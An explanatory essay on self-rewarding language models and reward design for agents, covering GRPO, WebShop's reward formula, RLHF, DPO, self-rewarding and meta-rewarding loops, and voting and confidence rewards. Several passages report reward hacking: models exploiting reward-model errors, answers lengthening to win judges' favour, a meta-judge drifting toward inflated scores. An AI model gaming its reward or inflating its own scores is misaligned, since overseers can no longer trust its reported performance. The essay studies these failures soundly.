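# Self-rewarding language models and the need for a hand-written reward in agent training

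## What a reward does in agent training, and why it is hard to write

A reward is a number attached to an output, and training changes the model so that outputs with higher rewards become more probable. People usually have to supply that number by writing a formula, building an automatic check or collecting human judgments. A self-rewarding language model supplies its own reward by scoring its outputs, or by measuring how far its answers agree with one another or how much probability it gives them. Self-reward might spare people the work of supplying rewards, and would spare them the most when training agents, which act over many steps and whose success is often hard to express as a formula.

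A language-model agent is a language model connected to an environment it can act on, such as a web browser, a database or a folder of code. It receives a task, writes an action, reads what the environment returns, and repeats until it signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on turns. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) gives an example from a text adventure in which the agent writes "go south" and the game returns a line placing it in front of a garden.

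The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action given everything that has happened so far. A *trajectory* is the full record of the agent's actions and the environment's responses in one attempt at a task. Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* that the policy assigns probabilities only to the tokens (words or parts of words) of its own actions, while the environment produces the other tokens in the trajectory. In their set-up, the *reward* is 1 or 0 for the whole trajectory. It arrives after the last turn, when tests check the final state of the environment, regardless of how the agent reached it.

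The example from here on is a shopping agent. A customer writes a request, and the agent searches a store, opens product pages, picks a size or colour, perhaps goes back and searches again, and then clicks "Buy". This sequence of clicks and pages is called the trajectory.

### From rewards to a change in the model

One widely used training method has the policy attempt the same task several times and then compares the attempts. Its name is group relative policy optimization, and it comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. Suppose the shopping agent attempts one request four times and the attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The method converts each reward into a *group-relative advantage*:

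advantage = (reward − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The mean is 0.5. Every score lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes the actions in the first and fourth trajectories more likely and those in the other two less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of the update, and a penalty helps keep the policy close to a reference copy of itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained this way, using 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step.

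Adding 10 to every score changes the rewards to 11, 10, 10 and 11 and the mean to 10.5, but leaves the advantages unchanged. Multiplying all four scores by 100 also leaves them unchanged, and *ViRA* (2026) proves this for any shift and any positive rescaling within a group. Training therefore uses only how attempts at the same task compare with one another. For right-or-wrong rewards, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites the whole objective as a set of contrasts between each correct output and each incorrect one, which makes four pairs in the example. In self-reward, the scorer only has to get the comparisons right, so it does no harm if its marks are all too generous by the same amount.

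If the four attempts all succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare and the group produces no update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calculates that 44% of groups would produce no update at the common group size of eight, based on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate tiny differences when rewards can take values between 0 and 1. If three attempts score 0.80 and the fourth scores 0.79, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73, a heavier penalty than the −1 for a failed attempt in the group scored 1, 0, 0, 1. *ViRA* gives the general result that the size of the gap cancels out, however small it is. If the four attempts were equally good and the 0.01 difference was scoring noise, training responds to that noise as strongly as it would to a real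 difference.

### Where rewards come from

The most direct source of a reward is a formula that people write for the task. When DeepSeek's model began to mix languages in its reasoning, DeepSeek added the share of words in the target language to the rest of the reward. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance. The formula was easy to write because language consistency can be measured by counting words.

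A *verifiable reward* comes from a check outside the model. For example, a program can compare the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek trained a first version of its model on such rewards, plus an equally weighted reward for correct formatting, and the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody had to grade the reasoning, but someone did have to supply the answers and tests, and many tasks have neither.

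Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was first developed for problems that are hard to specify, according to Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The textbook divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow requests. They then collect human preferences between outputs and fit a *reward model* to them. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

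The fitting works as follows. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. They then adjusted a neural network so that its scores predicted the answers:

probability that a person prefers clip 1 = exp(score 1) / (exp(score 1) + exp(score 2))

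If one clip scores one point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so the zero point is arbitrary here too. With about an hour of human feedback, the method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. People could recognise a good backflip, but Christiano and colleagues saw no clear way to write a reward for one by hand.

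A reward model is a learned approximation, though, and the model being trained can learn to exploit its mistakes. DeepSeek did not use reward models for mathematics and code because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which the reward rises without improving performance on the intended task. It used them for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage. An earlier DeepSeek model produced the preference labels for the helpfulness reward model by comparing pairs of answers, so a language model was already replacing the human judges.

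### A formula for a shopping agent

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated store with 1.18 million products from Amazon and 12,087 written requests, and gave it a reward that a program can compute. When the agent clicks "Buy", the program compares the chosen product with the request:

reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

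One request is for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. It is scored on two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. An agent that buys a waterproof black-and-blue pair with hard soles for 80 dollars matches three of the four and earns 0.75. The reward also includes a type match because very different goods can share labels. For example, butter and plant-based meat may both be "cruelty-free".

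The formula can be computed automatically only because people did a lot of work beforehand. Yao and colleagues extracted candidate phrases from the listings, reviewed the top 200 in each category by hand and settled on a pool of 670 attributes, which the agent never sees. Paid workers wrote each request while looking at a particular target product, so every request had a known correct answer.

Even then, the scores differed from human judgment. In *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*, Yang, Chen and Narasimhan, three of the environment's creators, report that the original formula gave an average score of 81.5%, while human evaluation gave 89.9%. Part of the gap came from a visible flaw in the formula, which required exact matches and so gave no credit to a listing that used a synonym. A revised formula that allows for similar wording gave 87.7%, closing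 most of the gap.

Suppose instead that the customer asks for "a present my father would like". The request includes no attributes, options or price limit, so the fraction equals 1 for every product in the store. Only the type match remains, and it compares the purchase with a target product that nobody has chosen. A developer could add an attribute such as "gift for dad", but any mug with those words in its listing would match. Whether the purchase was a good one depends on facts outside the store: what the father enjoys, what he already owns, and how he reacts when he opens the parcel, days after the trajectory has ended.

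A developer who knew this father could perhaps write a passable formula for him (fishing, under 50 dollars, nothing he already has), but it would be useless for the next customer. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem with negotiating agents. One user may want a stubborn negotiator and another a "versatile" one, and the reward has to be designed again for each new user. It is also not obvious what formula would capture versatility. The other sources of reward do not obviously help. A verifiable check needs an answer key, and there is none for choosing a present. A reward model fitted to many people's choices would capture what people tend to like as presents, which is some help, but it would not capture one man's taste.

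### One number at the end

Even when the formula fits the request, it produces only one number per trajectory, at the moment of purchase. The human experts Yao and colleagues recorded went through 11.3 pages on average before buying, and in one case 114. If an agent searches well and finds the right shoe but picks the wrong size, its reward is lower than that of its better attempts. The basic form of the method gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage, so the good search becomes less probable along with the wrong size. Good searches turn up more often in good trajectories, so this evens out, but only over many attempts. *DeepSeekMath* notes that a reward only at the end may be insufficient even for complex math problems, which involve no environment.

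Long tasks also make success rare. If the reward is 1 for a perfect purchase and 0 otherwise, an agent that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in about 9% of 11-step attempts, and roughly half of all groups of eight attempts contain no success. Over 20 steps the success rate is near 1%, and about nine in ten groups contain no success, so the agent learns nothing from them. Partial credit like WebShop's eases this problem, but it can raise the average score without producing more perfect purchases. When Yao and colleagues took an agent that had learned from human demonstrations and trained it further on their reward, its average score rose from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100, while its rate of perfect purchases fell from 29.1% to 28.7%. Its trajectories also shortened from 9.4 pages to 4.8, and it chose the right options less often. An agent trained on the reward alone, without demonstrations,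 did worse than a fixed rule that pastes the request into the search box and buys the first result. These models were small by later standards, and Yao and colleagues suspect that the shift from ordinary text to shopping was the cause, so the sparse reward may not be entirely responsible.

A reward for the whole trajectory can improve an agent's results without improving its typical step. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained a model on such rewards and then compared its next actions with those of the untrained model in identical situations. In multi-turn programming, the trained model completed more tasks, but its action was better in only 46.8% of cases. It had become better at recovering from errors, and just after a mistake its action was better in 67.3% of cases.

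The natural remedy is to reward each step. Wang and Ammanabrolu found that rewards at every turn speed up training, though how well they work depends heavily on the algorithm. Zhu and colleagues found that step rewards removed much of the weakness in a small grid game where the exact value of each move can be computed, but they add that such precise signals are rarely available in realistic tasks. For the shopping agent, somebody would have to decide how many points a good search query is worth when the request is a present for a father, which is harder than scoring the present itself.

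### The argument for self-reward

The customer has already described the goal in words. Kwon and colleagues tried to use such descriptions directly. After each round of a simple game, a program prompted the language model GPT-3 with the task, the user's description or examples of the desired behaviour, and the outcome, to judge whether the outcome satisfied the user. The program converted "yes" to a reward of 1 and "no" to 0. Agents trained this way matched the users' objectives more accurately, by 35% on average, than agents whose reward came from a conventional model fitted without the descriptions. The games were small, and GPT-3 was separate from the agent it scored. In self-reward, by contrast, a single model acts, scores its own attempts, trains on the scores and repeats the process.

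The case that this frees people from writing a numerical reward for agents rests on five premises:

1. **A model can turn a description in words into a training signal.** Since training uses comparisons, the model need not measure a father's pleasure on any scale. It has to rank four candidate presents in roughly the right order.
2. **It can judge its own work well enough to learn from it.** The model that chose the mug must be able to recognise, at least more often than not, that the fishing reel was the better choice.
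3. **This holds for whole trajectories.** The judgment must extend from a single answer to a long record of searches, pages and clicks, including steps whose effects appear only later.
4. **The signal survives being optimised.** After thousands of updates towards higher scores, a higher score must still mean a better present.
5. **People then have no reward left to specify.** The customer's sentence must be enough, with no formula, answer key or list of criteria that somebody wrote behind the scenes.

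## The loop in which a model scores its own answers

The first premise is that a model can turn a description in words into a training signal. Kwon and colleagues trained game-playing agents on GPT-3's yes-or-no answers. This tested the premise in its easiest form, because the judge was a separate model that did not change during training. For each game, the researchers still had to write two small programs by hand, one to turn the agent's moves into text for GPT-3 and one to read its reply.

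The longest game was a negotiation of up to 100 steps, in which an agent and a partner divided up books, hats and balls. A user who wants a "versatile" negotiator supplies three sample negotiations, each labelled yes or no with a short explanation. To check the results, Kwon and colleagues wrote their own definition of each style (a versatile agent never makes the same proposal twice) and kept it out of the prompt. GPT-3's rewards agreed with these definitions 90% of the time, while a conventional model fitted to the same three examples agreed with them 50% of the time. Agents that learned from GPT-3's rewards negotiated in the right style in 80% of cases, compared with 84% for agents that learned from the definitions themselves.

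Never repeating a proposal is only part of what people mean by versatility, so agreement with the definitions is only partial evidence. In a small pilot study that didn't use the definitions, ten people each picked a style, such as "polite" or "considerate", and labelled three sample negotiations. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated agents that had learned their style 3.72 on average and agents that had learned the opposite style 1.56.

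Agents could learn from imperfect rewards. In a set of two-player games with four possible outcomes each, GPT-3 was asked to pick the outcomes that met an objective such as equal payoffs. Its picks were free of wrong outcomes in only 61% of cases, yet the agents chose a suitable outcome 88% of the time, because an agent needs to find only one. The explanations mattered more, since in a game about accepting or rejecting a split of money, the rewards were about 32% less accurate when GPT-3 was given a single example without its explanation.

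### One model in both roles

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, gave both jobs to the same model. Their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Take a pretrained language model and train it to imitate two sets of seed examples. One set contains requests with good answers that people wrote. The other contains answers with scored evaluations, which show the model how to judge.
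2. Have a language model write new prompts in the manner of earlier ones.
3. Have the current model write four different answers to each prompt.
4. Have the same model score each answer from 0 to 5. Do this three times and average the scores.
5. Keep the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers as a preference pair, and drop the prompt if their scores are equal.
6. Train the model on these pairs with a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Then return to step 2 with the new model.

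The judge scores each answer by adding up points on a five-point rubric. An answer earns one point for relevant information, a second for addressing a substantial part of the question, and a third for usefully answering its basic elements. The fourth point requires a clear, comprehensive answer from the perspective of an AI assistant, and the fifth requires expert quality with nothing superfluous. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total. It uses the same rubric for every prompt, and the rubric's wording strongly affects the judge's accuracy.

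Suppose the prompt is "What should I give my father, who likes fishing, for his birthday?" The answers and scores in this table are invented:

| Answer | Three scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A mug with "Best Dad" on it | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 |
| A fishing reel, with advice on choosing one | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 |
| A list of ten popular presents | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |
| A day on a lake with a guide | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |

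The loop keeps the reel as the chosen answer and the mug as the rejected one, and discards the other two. If the judge had given the reel a 3 instead of a 5, the reel's mean score would have been 3.67 and the day on the lake would have been chosen. Training on that pair would have had much the same effect, since either answer is better than the mug. Using only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers gives the loop some protection against noisy scores, but not when all four answers are about equally good, because the highest and lowest scores then differ mainly by chance.

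### The DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the training method in step 6 as a way to learn from preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which for one preference pair is:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(chosen) / p_ref(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected) ) ] )

- p(chosen) and p(rejected) are the probabilities that the policy gives to the two complete answers, given the prompt.
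- p_ref is the probability that a reference model gives to the same answer. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before the round began.
- Each log ratio measures how far training has moved an answer's probability. It is zero if nothing has changed, positive if the answer has become more probable and negative if it has become less so.
- β is a positive number that sets how strongly a given change in probability counts. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1.
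- σ turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1, by the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The result is the probability, according to the policy, that the chosen answer is the better one.

At the start of a round the policy and the reference are identical, so both log ratios are zero, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer is 200 tokens long and training makes each token about 8% more probable, the whole answer becomes about three million times as probable and its log ratio is 15. If the rejected answer becomes less probable by the same factor, its log ratio is −15 and the difference between the two is 30. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 3, σ gives 0.95, and the loss falls to 0.05.

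The formula comes from the same objective as RLHF. There, training raises the reward while a penalty, with β as its price, discourages the policy from moving away from the reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the exact solution to that trade-off:

best probability = p_ref × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives β × log(p / p_ref) + β × log Z. Since Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting this difference into the preference formula that Christiano and colleagues used for their video clips gives the DPO loss.

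The derivation also shows that any model trained with DPO has an *implicit reward*, β × log(p / p_ref), which a program can calculate without prompting the model to judge anything. The reward is high for answers that training has made much more probable.

The loss depends only on which answer the judge scored higher, as the first premise assumes. A narrow and doubtful win therefore counts as much as a clear one. For example, a pair with mean scores of 4.33 and 4.00 trains the model in the same way as a pair with means of 4.33 and 2.33.

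### What the experiment found

Yuan and colleagues ran the loop on Llama 2 70B, a language model Meta released in 2023. Their seed examples came from Open Assistant, a public collection in which people had ranked several answers to the same request. They used 3,200 top-ranked answers as examples for the model to imitate. A version of the model trained on those answers then wrote scored evaluations to serve as judging examples, and the researchers kept only the evaluations that put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. They then removed some of the evaluations that gave the most common score, 4, which left 1,630.

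A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts. The first round of self-reward yielded 3,964 preference pairs and the second yielded 6,942. The researchers decided when to stop training by having Claude 2, a model from another company, compare outputs saved along the way, so the loop was not entirely closed.

| | After seed training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
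| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Correct answers on GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Mean answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate is the share of the model's answers that GPT-4 prefers. The win rate doubled in two rounds. The researchers also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and found the same trend. For ordinary written questions, a rubric in words gave a signal that a model could learn from.

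The second row of the table shows that the judge agreed with people more often after each round, which is surprising because the rounds contained no further examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging is itself a form of instruction following, so a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at judging. Before it saw any judging examples, the model agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs. The seed examples, which used human rankings, added 13.6 percentage points, and the two rounds of self-reward added only 3.0.

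The loop also worked much less well without those examples. When Yuan and colleagues left them out, the model often failed to give a score in the required format, and the scores it did give clustered around 4. Most prompts therefore produced no usable pair, and the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 pairs. The resulting models still improved on the starting point, but were far worse than those trained with the examples.

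To improve, the model also needed to learn from the contrast between good and bad answers. In another trial, the researchers skipped DPO and trained the model to imitate 11,254 of its own answers that had scored a perfect 5. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the starting model and lost 30%.

The model improved little in mathematics. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell slightly. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, its combined score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17, while its score for the other categories rose from 8.55 to 9.10. Yuan and colleagues point out that their seed prompts contained little reasoning, and they infer that the training mostly helped the model use its existing knowledge better.

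The growth in length makes the win rates harder to interpret, because judges, including GPT-4, tend to favour longer answers. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of loop on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with a tenth as many parameters. Its win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4% over three rounds. Nearly all of this apparent improvement came from longer answers, since the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judges' bias, rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%.

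The plain loop does seem to help larger models. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran it on Llama 3.1 70B, and the length-controlled rate rose from 20.0% to 35.6%. The rate also doubled, from 12.7% to 25.5%, on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, though Zhou and colleagues had found no lasting gain on a Mistral model of that size. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, Wang, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o, a much stronger model, to prepare their judging examples. Better training in judging may explain the different results, but the two studies differ in other ways too.

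Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary. They had trained three models in a single setting and did not know whether further rounds would help, though they expected the gains to level off. They had not evaluated safety or studied whether reward hacking could occur, such as a model learning to inflate its own score.

### Fixed judges and moving judges

Language models had supplied rewards for other language models before this. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, has a language model give feedback on answers and revise them. Developers fit a reward model to the resulting data, then keep it fixed while using it to train the policy by reinforcement learning. This approach is known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In 2023, Lee and colleagues found that it worked roughly as well as RLHF. They also tried using the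 judge's scores directly, without a reward model, but this took a lot of computation because the judge had to run throughout training.

These results, like those of Kwon and colleagues, support the first premise because in each case a model turned written instructions into useful rewards. They provide less evidence about the second premise, that a model can judge its own work, because the judge was fixed or separate from the policy.

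A fixed judge does not become more accurate over several rounds of training, and it may do worse if the policy begins to produce answers unlike any the judge has seen. In a self-rewarding loop, the judge changes whenever the policy does. It can improve, as it did slightly for Yuan and colleagues, but its mistakes also go into the training of the next judge.

### Training the judge

In the original loop, DPO trains the model to write better answers, and any improvement in its judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training for the judge. The same model also serves as a *meta-judge*, which compares two evaluations of the same answer and picks the more accurate one.

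For each prompt, the model writes seven answers and evaluates each one 11 times. The algorithm then selects the answer whose scores vary most, because its evaluation is the least certain. The meta-judge compares the evaluations of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and a rating system like that used in chess turns the wins and losses into a ranking. The top and bottom evaluations become a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs alongside the ordinary pairs of answers.

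The researchers also changed how the loop selects answers, to keep the answers from growing longer. The loop now takes the shortest of the answers that score close to the best as the chosen answer, and the longest of those that score close to the worst as the rejected one. The researchers had to write this rule and tune its threshold by hand.

The experiment used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model that had already learned to follow instructions. Training on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples raised its length-controlled win rate from 22.9% to 25.5%. From there, four rounds of the plain loop with the length rule raised it to 35.5%, and four rounds with the meta-judge raised it to 39.4%. Training the judge added about 4 percentage points to the 10 that the model gained without it.

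After four rounds, the trained judge could usually tell its best answer from its worst, but it was not much better than chance on ordinary pairs. The researchers had it rank seven answers and asked GPT-4 to compare the ones it ranked first and last. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the trained judge 79.3% of the time and with the plain loop's judge 78.4% of the time. On a different set of pairs, for which GPT-4 had already picked a clear winner, agreement was only 57.4% and 53.0%, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%.

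The meta-judge developed biases of its own. After one round of training, it chose the evaluation with the higher score 97.7% of the time, up from 63%. When two evaluations gave the same score, it chose the one presented first 88% of the time, up from 48%. The judge learned from these choices, and its mean score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to tell good answers from very good ones. The researchers trained the judge in only the first two of the four rounds. Adding a meta-judge had shifted the original problem from the judge to the meta-judge, since nothing in the loop trained the meta-judge to be accurate.

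### Disagreement as a warning

Since the judge will make mistakes, another approach tries to limit how much the model learns from doubtful verdicts. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *CREAM* that the loop does harm when the judge has to choose between two answers of similar quality. The choice is then close to random, but DPO trains the model as if the choice were certain, and the error carries over into the next round.

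Researchers working with models of about 7 billion parameters found that prompted judging was too unreliable at that size, with performance falling in the first round. They replaced it with the implicit reward from DPO. This departs from the first premise, because the score now depends only on which answers earlier training has made more probable, not on any description in words.

CREAM estimates how far to trust a ranking by comparing it with the ranking from the previous version of the model. The model writes five answers to a prompt, which form ten pairs. Suppose the current and previous versions agree on the order of eight pairs and disagree on two. The rank correlation is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6, and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 gives a consistency of (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.8. CREAM averages this figure over all prompts. If the average is 0.8, the loss gives a weight of 0.8 to each preference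 pair as labelled and 0.2 to the same pair in reverse. Training then pushes the probability that the policy assigns to each label towards 80%, whereas plain DPO would push it towards 100%.

Wang, He and colleagues ran the loop for longer than Yuan and colleagues had. They measured average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and mathematics, all with known answers. Llama 3 began at 80.2%. The plain loop, which also used the implicit reward, raised this to 81.0% after one round, but accuracy then fell every round, to 68.6% after the fifth. With CREAM, accuracy peaked at 83.7% after three rounds and was still 82.7% after five.

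In the first round, the average consistency was only 0.39, so the loss gave more weight to the reverse of the model's ranking than to the model's own ranking. Accuracy still rose from 80.2% to 81.7%. Wang, He and colleagues consider the low consistency acceptable, but it suggests that some of the benefit may come from softening the labels, regardless of how good the ranking is.

After each round of the plain loop on Mistral-7B, Zhou and colleagues compared the preferences of the prompted judge with those of the implicit reward from the same version of the model. The two conflicted on about half of all pairs, as would be expected if they were unrelated.

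The method discards the pairs on which the two sets of preferences disagree and runs DPO on the rest. It also adds a loss term that pulls the two sets towards each other, and it averages the prompted judge's judgments over two wordings of the prompt and both orders of the answers. Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, while the plain loop started and ended at 10.7%. The individual parts mattered less than this contrast suggests. In the last round, the full method gained 6.4 percentage points, and removing either the filter or the extra loss term reduced that gain by about 2.5 points or slightly less.

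Pairs on which the two signals agreed were also more likely to match the correct labels on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Agreement is therefore somewhat informative, even when both signals come from the same model. But it cannot reveal a mistake that both signals share. Both tend to favour long answers, so Zhou and colleagues had to add a length penalty by hand.

### Keeping good and bad answers apart

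Even a model that judges its answers accurately can run out of useful comparisons, because its worst answers improve along with its best. Wang, Wang and colleagues measured this effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Over four rounds of the plain loop, the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size. They used GPT-4o-mini to score the answers so that changes in the model's own judging could not affect the result.

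The DPO loss explains why this slows learning. For a single pair, the update to the model is proportional to:

β × (1 − σ(z)) × [ gradient of log p(chosen) − gradient of log p(rejected) ]

Here z is everything inside σ in the loss. The factor 1 − σ(z) equals 0.5 at the start of a round and shrinks as the policy learns to separate the two answers. Each gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises its answer's probability fastest. If the two answers are near-paraphrases, their gradients are almost the same and largely cancel. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the difference between the gradients is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the answers.

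Their remedy takes the two answers from different stages of training:

1. The current model and the original seed-trained model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14.
2. The chosen answer is the current model's best. The rejected answer is the lowest-scoring of the 14, which may come from either model.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the current model scores one of them above the chosen answer, it takes that answer's place.
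4. The current model, and not the temporary one, then goes through DPO on the improved pairs.

Each round takes about twice as much compute as a round of the plain loop, so Wang, Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of their method with four of the plain loop. On Llama 3.1 8B, their method reached a win rate of 29.4%, against 19.7% for the plain loop. Most of the benefit came from using old answers as the rejected ones, since a version without the future model reached 29.1% after four rounds. On Llama 3.1 70B, the win rates were almost the same (33.7% against 32.9%), but the length-controlled rates differed more (38.7% against 35.6%).

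This method makes the judge's task easier without making the judge more accurate, because a strong new answer is easier to tell from a weak old one than from another strong one. Wang, Wang and colleagues say that the method would fail if plain self-reward brought no improvement.

It is unclear whether any of these repairs makes a separate judge unnecessary. Wang, Wang and colleagues tried replacing the model's own scores with those of outside judges. In both the plain and the repaired loop, a judge with 6 billion parameters gave similar results and one with 13 billion gave better ones. Zhou and colleagues found the reverse on Mistral-7B, where a strong outside reward model brought the length-controlled win rate to 15.9%, compared with 24.9% for their own method. They suspect that the outside model was less reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on.

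In the *CREAM* experiments, the outcome depended on which model was being trained. After two rounds, Llama 3 scored 83.4% with CREAM and 82.1% with an outside reward model that could also use the correct answers to the training questions. The weaker Llama 2 started at 49.4% and reached 59.4% with the outside rewards, but only 50.5% with CREAM. With the plain self-rewarding loop, it fell to 40.1%.

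## Rewards from the model's own agreement and confidence

In Yuan and colleagues' loop and its successors, a judge reads a rubric and writes a verdict. A simpler kind of self-reward counts how many of the model's sampled answers agree, or uses the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. This reward uses no description of the goal, so it doesn't support the first premise. It also replaces the second premise, that a model can judge its own work, with the statistical assumption that the answers a model gives most often, or most confidently, tend to be right. Researchers have mostly tested this on mathematics problems, because they can hide the known answers during training and use them afterwards to check what the model learned.

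### Voting

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, introduced the *majority-vote reward*. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program extracts the final answer from each, and the commonest answer takes the place of the missing answer key:

reward of a solution = 1 if its answer is the commonest among the samples, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the problem is "Nine people each shake hands once with everyone else. How many handshakes is that?" and eight sampled solutions end in 72, 36, 72, 45, 36, 72, 81 and 64. Majority voting selects the most common answer, even if it has less than half the votes, so it selects 72 with three votes. The three solutions that end in 72 get a reward of 1 and the other five get 0. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so the group-relative advantages are +1.29 for the solutions that end in 72 and −0.77 for the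 rest.

The correct answer is 36, because 9 × 8 counts every handshake twice. Training on this vote makes the double-counting mistake more probable and penalizes the two correct solutions just as much as the one that ended in 81. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects more generally that voting reduces all the samples to a single answer and discards the rest of the information in their distribution.

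*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons a vote can go wrong. The first is bad luck in sampling. If the model gives the correct answer, 36, with probability 0.40 and a wrong answer, 72, with probability 0.25, eight samples will still sometimes contain more 72s than 36s. Drawing more samples fixes this. The second is that the model's most probable answer is wrong. If 72 were the most probable answer, drawing more samples would make the vote more likely to choose it. This bias generally can't be detected from the samples without some outside check. The paper's method therefore addresses only sampling luck, by making more cautious updates on problems where the vote looks unreliable. It matched or beat the strongest earlier voting method in 24 of 30 settings.

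The early results were still good. *TTRL* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on test problems without their answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the accuracy of the model's majority answer over 64 samples rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, even a single answer was more accurate on average than the majority answer had been before. This is puzzling because a majority vote can only return the answer the model already gives most often.

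*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) used the same reward and gave a reason to expect some improvement. A majority answer is usually more accurate than a single answer, so it is a slightly better training target than the model's typical output. This advantage is a form of *generation-verification gap*, the amount by which a model is better at recognising good outputs than at producing them. The reward should help as long as the gap stays positive.

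*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) removed the human-written problems as well. One model wrote problems on a given topic and solved them. The solver received the majority-vote reward. The problem-writer's reward was 1 when the solver's answers partly agreed, which suggested that the problem was suitably difficult. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. But a reward for correct formatting alone raised accuracy to 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on linear equations, so most of the gain on linear equations may have had little to do with the votes.

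### Measuring confidence

A *confidence reward* needs only one output, because a program computes it from the model's probabilities. At each position t in an output of T tokens, the model has a probability distribution p_t over the next token. Two common rewards average a property of these distributions:

self-certainty = (1/T) × sum over t of KL(U ‖ p_t)

negative token entropy = −(1/T) × sum over t of H(p_t)

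U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary the probability 1/V. KL(U ‖ p) is the sum over all tokens of (1/V) × log((1/V) / p(token)), and it measures how far p is from uniform. H(p) is the entropy, the sum of −p(token) × log p(token), and it is highest when the model is most uncertain. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, a single position would contribute:

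| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 | −0.94 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | −0.17 |

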